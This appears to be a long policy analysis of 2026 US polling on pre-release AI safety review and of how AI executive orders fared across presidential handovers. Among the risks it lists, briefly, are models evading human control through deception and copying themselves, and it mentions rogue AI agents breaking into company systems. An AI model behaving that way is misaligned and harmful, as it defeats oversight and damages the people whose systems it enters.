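The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June, just before Anthropic received the Commerce directive. According to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), respondents read that some officials feared red tape, while others thought advanced models might need a safety review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed". They were then asked to choose between "light-touch oversight", in which the government would rely mostly on companies to test their own models, and "safety review", in which it would create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. Safety review won by 68% to 20%, with the support of 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents.

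In the same poll, 62% of Republicans wanted review to be required and 24% preferred it to be voluntary. Trump had signed an order for voluntary review eight days before the poll began, so most Republicans in the sample wanted a stricter policy than their own president's. After a description of CAISI and a warning that a future administration could weaken or eliminate it, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported authorising it through legislation.

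Verasight, a commercial survey firm, questioned 1,690 adults a week later, while Fable 5 was offline. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 81% would give the federal government authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", including 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans. Support for independent review of the most powerful systems was higher, at 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans.

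These figures are probably too high. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gave people four degrees of support and opposition on these items but no "unsure" option. Elsewhere in the survey, 56% said they did not know enough about the dispute over Anthropic's model to have an opinion. The question about blocking a release also assumes that someone has already found a risk. It leaves out who would decide and how serious the risk would have to be, the points Anthropic and the government were arguing about.

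Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also campaigns for AI safeguards, commissioned Morning Consult to question 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 81% would let the government delay a release if national security experts had identified a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. When told that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced systems before release, 76% supported it. Some of the other questions favoured one answer. One offered a choice between Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" and David Sacks's "we've got to let the private sector cook", and 71% chose Bessent's statement while 12% chose Sacks's. Another offered a review like the one for new medicines, a requirement for government approval, or "neither", so anyone who picked a policy had to pick a strict one.

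Both advocacy groups want more regulation, so pollsters without a stake in the matter are a useful check. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate the use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that a Reuters/Ipsos poll in October asked registered voters about stricter regulation. The table also includes *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project.

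| Poll | Month in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | June | Prefers formal review before wide release | 76% | 64% |
| Verasight | June | Government should be able to block a risky system | 83% | 80% |
| ARI | May | Government should be able to delay a dangerous release | — | 81% |
| Quinnipiac University | March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% |
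| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Supports stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
| Navigator Research | October | Wants more regulation | 74% | 61% |

In the four general polls, 58% to 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, close to the 64% who chose formal review in the AI Policy Institute's survey, so the advocacy groups did not create that majority with slanted questions. But "regulation" can also mean protecting jobs or children, so the university and news agency polls can't confirm the much higher figures for a power to block or delay a release.

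In May, Politico's *Poll* found that only 13% of Trump's voters thought the federal government should stay out of AI and let the market decide. About three quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Anthropic, which is involved in the dispute, likewise reported that Americans did not divide heavily by party on most questions in its own AI survey.

Military uses of AI are an exception. Quinnipiac University found that 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported the military's use of AI to select targets. On surveillance for security purposes, the figures were 61% and 30%. State legislators surveyed in 2021 split similarly over autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

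### How wording changes the party gap

Two questions from the AI Policy Institute's poll show how easily the gap moves, because the same people answered both.

| | Formal review | Existing testing |
|---|---|---|
| What the question described | A new review process, with a comparison to new drugs | Tests that the government was already arranging with AI companies |
| What it asked | Which of two approaches people preferred | Whether they supported or opposed the tests |
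| Democrats in favour | 76% | 56% |
| Republicans in favour | 64% | 65% |
| Which party was more supportive | Democrats, by 12 points | Republicans, by 9 points |

Republicans gave almost the same answer both times, while Democratic support fell by 20 points. The second question described something the Trump administration was doing and quoted critics who feared "too much influence over private technology companies". Either detail, or the change of format, could have lowered Democratic support. With roughly 350 respondents from each party, the nine-point Republican lead might be partly due to chance, but a 20-point drop among the same Democrats is too large to be explained by chance.

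An executive order, which the poll wrongly described as still under consideration, had the support of 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. A bill in Congress that would require safety tests had the support of 72% of each party. Since the parties were also even on the bill, White House involvement can't fully explain why Democrats were no more supportive of the order than Republicans.

Survey answers also depend on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was a set of mandatory safety measures. A person could choose the ban in the first question and the safety measures in the second without changing their mind. Similarly, the 68% who chose formal review preferred it to leaving companies to test themselves, and a different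 alternative might have produced a different number.

The gap also widens when a question asks people to judge the government's record. Democrats were 29 points more likely than Republicans to tell Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough, and 22 points more likely to tell the Annenberg Public Policy Center that it had done too little. Under Trump, giving either answer means criticising a Republican administration, so these questions probably exaggerate how much the parties' voters disagree about policy.

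### Trust in the government that would do the reviewing

People's confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively changed with the president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys that measured this confidence in 2024, when Biden was president, and in February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
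| The government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The simplest explanation is that people trust regulators more when their own party appoints them. Two surveys can't prove this, because much else happened in AI between them. Most Republicans also lacked confidence in the government, even with Trump in charge. In May, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported a similar pattern in a poll of 2,064 adults. Two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, but Republicans were divided.

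The parties split much further on questions that name leaders. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, about ten points narrower than on immigration or inflation, but it was more than twice the gap on whether the government had done too little.

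Distrusting the government does not lead people to trust AI companies. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. Support for the government was nearly the same in both parties, at 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, so Democrats who doubted that Trump's officials would regulate well could still prefer them to the industry. Only 9% of the sample thought that companies proposed regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they did it mainly for their own benefit. Navigator Research found that people most trusted independent experts from outside government and industry, the kind of evaluator that Lori Trahan wants to write into law.

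When Verasight asked respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of the company's model, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Among Republicans, 38% chose the government and 9% chose the company.

Anthropic had not become a partisan brand. The Harris Poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in the country every year, and Axios publishes the results by party. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, even though Trump had publicly attacked the company. It ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th. But a reputation score covers much more than safety, and many people barely know Anthropic, since only about half of Verasight's respondents had heard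 of Claude.

### How much the issue weighs in a vote

Before the midterms, polls differed on which party voters preferred on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans over Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%. The difference was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

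YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026) suggests why such results are unstable. In June, 17% of respondents thought Democrats did a better job on AI, 17% thought Republicans did, and 32% said the parties were about the same. The other 34% weren't sure, the highest share for any of the 28 issues in the survey. If a pollster presses such people to name a party, many will probably guess. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and its polling partner NORC, which also found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

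Support for caution weakens when a question presents a trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans in a September Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were still split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters put particular weight on keeping the lead. In Politico's May poll, 54% of Trump voters who did not identify with his MAGA movement put safety and regulation first even if China developed AI faster, while MAGA voters divided evenly, 42% to 42%.

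Navigator Research found in October that more people wanted the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that favours regulation, surveyed almost 6,200 people, mainly in six states. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* concluded that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who wanted to override state AI laws. However, a survey question isolates one position, while a real candidate also has a party label and views on taxes, abortion and immigration.

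The November election results support that caution. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls showing that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed having one built in their community, and most of those opponents still voted for Republican candidates. Data centres can raise household electricity bills, and people can see them. The rules for releasing a new model are much more remote from voters' daily lives, so they probably moved even fewer votes.

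### How an experiment isolates a party cue

An ordinary poll can't show whether voters take their views on AI from politicians. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that Democrats and supporters of the German Greens favoured AI moderation more than other parties' supporters did, a pattern it called "consistent with party cues". The same pattern would appear if those parties attracted people who already favoured moderation.

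A randomised experiment can separate the two explanations. The pollster randomly splits respondents into two groups and shows both the same proposal, but tells only one group that a particular politician supports it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in ideology, age and everything else, so any difference in support beyond chance comes from the name. Researchers measure the effect on Republicans by subtracting their support without the name from their support with it. They do the same for Democrats, then compare the two effects to see whether the name widened the gap between the parties.

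Verasight ran an experiment in June on Bernie Sanders's proposal to transfer 50% of AI companies' stock to a public fund. It told 841 people that Sanders had proposed the legislation and 849 that "a Senator" had.

| | "A Senator" | Sanders named | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 69% | 64% | −5 points |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% | −11 points |

If about a third of each group were Republicans, the 11-point effect has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Sanders's name probably reduced Republican support, but the true effect could be anywhere from very small to about 20 points. Verasight did not publish the Democratic figure for the version that named him, so its report doesn't show whether naming him widened the gap between the parties. The overall drop of five points is at the edge of what chance could produce.

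The experiment also tested support for public ownership of companies, which is an older and more ideological question than safety testing, so its results may not carry over to model review. Sanders is known for his views on wealth, and Republicans may have inferred from his name that the plan was more radical than it sounded, rather than rejecting it out of party loyalty. Even so, almost half of them supported it.

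Few published experiments test how cues from parties or politicians affect opinion on AI policy, and no known experiment attaches Trump's name, or a Democrat's, to pre-release review. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, offers indirect evidence from other policies. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, so Barber and Pope randomly assigned people to hear that he supported the liberal position, that he supported the conservative one, or nothing about his position. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told he supported. The effect was strongest among people who approved of Trump, strong Republicans and those who knew little about politics.

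Trump has both supported and opposed AI oversight too, and most voters know little about it, so a similar effect is plausible. But AI frightens people in a way the minimum wage does not, and a politician may find that fear harder to change than an opinion about wages.

### Whether voters follow leaders on AI

The most direct way to test whether Republicans follow Trump on compulsory review would be to describe the same plan to everyone, telling some people at random that he supports it, others that he opposes it, and a third group nothing about him. If Republicans followed him, their support would be clearly higher in the first group than in the second. A similar test could use a leading Democrat. ARI's poll can't show whether Trump's name affected the 76% support for the testing plan, because every respondent who heard about the plan also heard that he was considering it.

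A panel survey offers weaker evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July, before and after Trump signed the review order and his administration restricted Anthropic's models. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose from 53% to 58%, and the share of Democrats rose from 77% to 80%. Both changes could be due to chance, as could the change in the whole sample. Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because a Republican who followed Trump might have concluded in June either that AI needed more regulation or that Trump had now provided enough.

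The same panel provides better evidence on data centres, where Trump's position has been clear. He supports building them, but the share of Republicans who oppose having one nearby rose from 39% to 54% in those four months.

A September poll suggests that Republican voters also differ from Trump on safety. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, began the day after Trump wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Among Republicans, 73% put safety ahead of innovation and 18% did the reverse. Asked about Trump's priority, 42% of Republicans said innovation and 28% said safety. 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI and 77% approved of his job as president, a gap mostly due to the many who had no opinion on his handling of AI.

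Voters' views on regulation can also shift without a signal from their own party's president. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and Biden was in office. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The respondents were officials, not ordinary voters, and the study could not rule out chance as the reason the increase was larger among Republicans. Still, it is hard to attribute the rise among Republicans to deference to a Democratic president.

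No published evidence yet shows that voters follow their party's leaders on pre-release review. One reason may be that the leaders have not given them a clear signal. In the September poll, 30% of Republicans did not know whether Trump cared more about innovation or safety, and the rest were divided. A presidential candidate who campaigned for or against review in 2028 could give many of these voters their first cue from their party on the subject.

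## What survived earlier changes of president

Party control of the White House has changed twice since Trump signed the first presidential order devoted to AI, in February 2019. Biden took office in January 2021 and kept Trump's AI orders in place. When Trump returned in January 2025, he revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day. Some of the work begun under that order continued. In June 2026, Trump signed the review order, which brought back testing before release.

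### The handover of 2021

Trump's Executive Order 13859, issued in 2019, told agencies to prioritize AI in their research spending. Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, covered the government's own use of AI. Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government* lists its principles, which include accuracy, reliability and benefits that outweigh costs. Congress also passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to the legal database CounselStack, less than three weeks before Biden took office.

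Biden revoked neither order, and he could not have repealed the statute on his own. But he quickly cancelled Trump's directives excluding undocumented immigrants from the census, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower has pointed out. The AI orders were easier to keep because they required almost nothing of private companies and neither party had campaigned against them. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of how a successor would treat a policy that delays a company's product.

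### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to require companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Commerce Department. These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or by evading human control through deception. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. A company in Anthropic's position in June 2026 therefore could not have avoided reporting by pointing to its classifiers.

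A model's abilities are hard to measure before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until the department set its own conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them, with the threshold set at 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the threshold for general models in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of that maximum.

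Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both from intruders. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, and say what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

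Biden's order required companies to report planned training, so officials could learn about a model months before anyone could use it. But it entitled them only to the company's account of its own tests. The 2026 review starts later and happens only if a developer comes forward, but it gives the government the model itself.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Biden left office, so the duty to report still depended on the order. A finished regulation would have been harder for Trump to repeal, because an agency generally has to go through another rulemaking to do so.

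### Which order revoked it, and when

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which lists it as item (ggg). He confirmed this in a letter to the speaker of the House that March. Congress printed the letter with the full text of the revoking order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Just Security mistakenly credits a different order, which Trump signed on 23 January.

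The 23 January order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed officials to find everything that agencies had done under Biden's Executive Order 14110 and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal of AI dominance. It is easy to mistake for the order that revoked Biden's, because it opens by stating that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But it later refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", which indicates that the revocation had already happened.

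Both steps were necessary because revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies have created under it. The AI Safety Institute, its agreements with developers and the budget office's rules for agencies all still existed on 21 January. So did *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a national security memorandum that Biden's 2023 order had called for. Trump's first-day order gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind.

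In 2015 Barack Obama issued an order declaring a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Biden's AI order amended it, using the emergency powers to seek reports from cloud companies whose foreign customers were training large models. Because of that amendment, Trump wrote the March letter, telling Congress that he had ended Biden's additions but that Obama's emergency "remains in effect". The emergency had by then lasted through three changes of party in the White House.

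### Ten policies and what became of them

The table applies the three levels of persistence to ten policies. The first three rows cover the 2021 handover, and the rest cover 2025 and later. Direction here means whether the successor kept government control as tight as before.

| Policy | Instrument | How long it lasted | Instrument survived? | Function survived? | Direction survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
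| AI research priorities | Executive order, 2019 | Through Biden's term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principles for agencies' own AI | Executive order, 2020 | Through Biden's term | Yes | Yes | Yes, and Biden added stricter rules |
| National AI Initiative | Statute, January 2021 | Through Biden's term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency powers over foreign cyberattacks | Executive order, 2015 | Still in effect in March 2025 | Yes | Yes, without Biden's additions | Mostly |
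| Developers' reporting duty | Executive order, October 2023 | Just under 15 months | No | Partly, through voluntary testing | No |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce Department office | Renamed in June 2025 | Yes, under a new name | Yes | No, recast around innovation |
| Testing agreements | Voluntary agreements, August 2024 | Renegotiated by May 2026 | In amended form | Yes | Looser in 2025, tighter in 2026 |
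| Rules for agencies' use and purchase of AI | Budget office memos, 2024 | About a year or less | No, replaced | Mostly | Looser |
| Chip export controls | Regulations, from October 2022 | Still in force, with changes | Yes | Partly | Looser |
| Export control on model weights | Regulation, January 2025 | Four months | No | No | No |

Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise Biden's two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced them in April. The new memos kept a chief AI officer in each agency and some required safeguards for high-impact uses, but put more weight on adopting AI quickly.

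Before June 2026, export law applied to AI almost entirely through chip controls, as Rozenshtein notes. Trump kept these controls but allowed sales to China that Biden's officials would probably have refused. The Commerce Department announced the rescission of the rule on model weights in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so the rule hardly took effect in practice. Rozenshtein dates the rescission earlier, writing that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office.

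In 2025 the administration dropped the reporting requirement and the control on model weights, the two measures that would have bound AI developers directly. It kept the voluntary arrangements with them in some form, and most of the rules for government agencies. The compulsory chip controls also survived, but they applied to chipmakers and foreign buyers.

### One row in full: the testing agreements

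The AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI built partly on Biden's order, but they did not lapse when Trump revoked it, because each was a separate arrangement between the institute and a company. They did fall under the review Trump ordered on 23 January.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI on 3 June 2025 but kept it inside NIST. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and gave the institute new duties, including guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. But he also told it to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity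 and chemical weapons.

Observers at the time disagreed about what the renaming meant. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) thought the renaming was "no accident" and marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both views have some support, because the list of tasks suggests that the center kept its function, while Lutnick's language suggests a change of direction.

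MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. The agreements therefore survived for at least 20 months, though amended. NIST did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the amendments were cosmetic.

The function clearly survived. NIST explained in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do without them. Staff from across the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total doesn't show how many took place before Trump's return, or whether the work slowed in 2025 and recovered later.

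In July 2025 the government seemed to be moving away from control over releases, since it had ended compulsory reporting and kept only voluntary tests. A year later it seemed to be moving towards control. By October 2026 the government's testing body had a third name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) calls it CAISSI and describes a new test, made with the AI data company Scale, that helps agencies judge the risks of models used in chemistry.

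### How long executive orders usually last

Two handovers are a small sample, but presidents have signed thousands of executive orders on other subjects. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), the best-known study of how long such orders survive, covers orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis to estimate the risk that an order still in force will be revoked at a given time, and how that risk changes with political conditions.

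Thrower argued that orders last longer when the president who signed them faced a Congress controlled by the other party, because such presidents write more moderate orders. Orders also last longer when they rest on a recent statute, and they are most at risk from a president whose views differ from the signer's. Knowt's study notes, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, report that divided government lowered the risk of revocation by 20%, recent statutory authority by 30%, and a foreign policy subject by 24%. These are relative reductions, so a 20% reduction would lower a 5% annual risk of revocation to 4%.

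Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated and extended the work, using nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. They found that about 74% of the orders they analysed had never been revoked. They also used a simpler measure than Thrower's, which was whether a president revoked the order in the next full presidential term. The average risk of revocation in that term was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had controlled Congress.

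The study focused on orders whose results are hard to undo, such as a sale of public land or the release of secret documents. Later presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. With political conditions held constant, these orders were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. Presidents have less reason to revoke them because doing so achieves less.

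Their supplement, *Executive Action that Lasts*, also reports that Thrower's dataset credited 65 revocations to the wrong president. After correcting it, they could make most of the political effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the most consistent. The 20% figure for divided government is therefore much less certain than the general finding that opponents revoke more.

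*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, counts amendments as well as revocations. It finds that presidents had altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013, revoking 31% and amending 21%. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile Congress and high public disapproval. Obama's 2012 order dividing the powers of the Defense Production Act among departments, for example, has survived with amendments. Trump changed it twice in 2026, most recently through *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), but never replaced it. The Act itself, which Biden used for his reporting duty, is still in everyday use.

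### How far the research carries over to AI

Biden's AI order lasted less than 15 months, far less than the historical averages would suggest. He signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which on Thrower's account should have helped it to last.

One reason is that Trump revoked an unusual number of orders in 2025. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 Clinton orders in 2001, Obama revoked nine Bush orders in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 Obama orders in all of 2017. On 20 January 2025 alone, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, a total he repeated in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The 78 included 67 executive orders, about two fifths of the 162 that Biden had signed. Lowande and Poznansky's data end two days before Biden took office and include no revocations on that scale. If Trump's successor follows his example,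 an estimate of 11% plus a few points will be far too low.

The one larger purge came in 1986, when Ronald Reagan cancelled more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. But the White House described those orders as obsolete or inactive. An order can thus stay in force on paper for decades after it has stopped having any effect, so counting unrevoked orders exaggerates how much policy survives. For AI, the count can also understate survival, because Biden's order was revoked but testing continued without it.

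The kind of order also matters. Lowande and Poznansky class orders that set up committees or ask agencies to write procedures as easily reversed. By that rule, both Biden's AI order and the review order are easily reversed. Trump also signed the review order while his party controlled both chambers of Congress, and they estimate that orders signed under those conditions tend to have slightly shorter lives.

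Their distinction is also useful for releases. A successor can lift a hold on a model in a day, but if a president lets a developer publish a dangerous open-weight model, no later president can get it back. A decision to permit a release can therefore outlast the president who made it, even if the successor disagrees.

An executive action may outlast a president if it strengthens the groups that would defend it. *Persistent unilateral action* (Foster 2024) makes this argument using a mathematical model in which interest groups spend resources to influence Congress and the president, and a group too weak to get a law may get an executive action instead. Foster's example is cannabis. Obama's Justice Department declined to enforce federal law against cannabis businesses that states had legalised, and an industry grew. Trump's attorney general withdrew the policy in January 2018, but two years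 later there was still no clear sign that enforcement had resumed. Foster contrasts this with the ban on federal aid to foreign groups that support abortion access, which Democratic presidents always lift and Republican presidents always reimpose.

The testing agreements look more like cannabis policy. Developers get access to evaluators who can work with classified material, and MacKenzie listed industry groups among the institute's supporters in 2025. The reporting duty required paperwork from developers and offered them nothing in return, and few of them defended it when it ended. However, Foster supports the theory with one case study, and nobody has tested it on technology policy.

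### Security needs or new events

Two explanations could account for what survived and what came back. The first is that every government wants to know about weapons and cyberattacks, so security work continues whoever is president. CAISI's 2025 instructions fit this well. Lutnick named cybersecurity and biosecurity, both of which were on Biden's list of test results. He also named malign foreign influence, though only from adversaries' AI systems, and he left out models that copy themselves. Two other security policies, Obama's cyber emergency and the chip controls, also outlasted the presidents who began them.

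But the measures Trump dropped in 2025 were security policies too. Biden based the reporting duty on a national defence statute and asked for test results on biological weapons and hacking. The control on model weights was meant to keep them from foreign rivals. A security purpose was not enough to save either measure. The ten rows better fit a narrower claim, that security work survives if it is voluntary for American developers or falls mainly on foreigners. But that claim is based on those same rows, so they can't be used to test it.

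The second explanation is that events brought back a policy the government had abandoned. More than 16 months passed between the revocation of Biden's order and the review order, and Anthropic's Mythos appeared in that time. Axios wrote in July 2026 that government approval before a wide release "would have been unthinkable just months ago". Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished its testing framework in August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Just Security argues that the tools Trump discarded in 2025 were designed to reveal the risks his officials were reacting to a year later. The 2023 order did ask for test results on software vulnerabilities, the area in which Mythos's abilities caused alarm.

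Events explain the timing and the new willingness to pressure companies, but not why CAISI was still testing models in 2025, before there was any such alarm. The most likely explanation is that a common interest in security kept a small, voluntary testing office alive through the first year of a hostile administration, and Mythos then gave officials a reason to demand more. A monthly count of CAISI's evaluations would help settle the question. Steady testing through 2025 would support the security explanation, while a near halt followed by a resumption after Mythos would support the events explanation.

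The ten rows are also closer to two independent cases than ten, because most of the 2025 decisions came from the same few officials within the same few months. In one handover the successor kept the previous president's AI orders, and in the other he revoked the main one. With so small a sample, the true rate at which successors keep such orders could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The two handovers also differed in which party took over, in whether Trump was leaving or entering office, and in what the orders did, since Biden's order made demands of companies that Trump's early orders had not. Nobody can tell from this record alone which difference mattered.

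Single cases still show that a new president can revoke an AI order on the first day in office, that testing can continue without the order, and that a president can later restore much of what he abolished.

AI policy has not yet passed between two presidents of the same party, and the longer record gives little reason to assume it would survive such a handover. Lowande and Poznansky found that most revoked orders were revoked by a president of the signer's own party, and 29% by the president who had signed them. Trump could still revoke the review order himself before January 2029.

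## Arguments and forecasts about the next president

The president who takes office in January 2029 could keep some parts of Trump's policy on AI releases and drop others. The policy has at least four parts: government testing before release, a power to restrict a release, federal limits on state law, and a general preference for light regulation. Biden had voluntary testing without the power to restrict a release. Trump has pursued all four, although the Commerce directive was far from light regulation.

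Early polls don't clearly favour either party. Axios reported an Emerson poll in which three Democrats each led both Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio by a few points. The three were Pete Buttigieg, who was Biden's transportation secretary, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York trailed Vance by 44% to 46%. Leads that small are weak evidence of who will win when the vote is two years away.

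### A Republican successor

A Republican president would hear from three groups that want different things. Accelerationists such as David Sacks want fast development and one national rule that overrides state laws. Security officials want to see new models early and to control which foreigners can use them. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley want compulsory testing. Republican governors who share the populists' suspicion of the industry want to keep their states' laws.

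The security officials have a practical interest that would outlast Trump, because an agency that uses one model in its operations will want early access to the next. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

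Vance has spoken about AI more than most contenders, and he leans towards the accelerationists. On 14 September 2026, after several AI executives had asked for regulation, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and that it reminded him of a Trojan horse, according to a video clip posted by the journalist Rupar (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, a guide to eight likely contenders, that Vance worries large companies want burdensome rules because smaller competitors could not afford them. Vance also rejected calls to slow development and said Americans "should not be scared", Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*.

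But Vance did not rule out legislation. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would deal with the risks and keep the country ahead of China. That position is compatible with Trump's voluntary review and with a modest statute, but hard to reconcile with a general licensing requirement for new models.

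Vance does not appear to have taken a public position of his own on the review order or the Commerce directive. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he named four aims: American leadership in AI, resistance to excessive regulation, systems free of ideological censorship, and benefits for American workers. Testing for dangerous abilities was not among them, but he gave the speech more than a year before Mythos alarmed the administration. His suspicion of large companies could turn him against the current framework, because officials explained it to the biggest developers and kept it from smaller ones.

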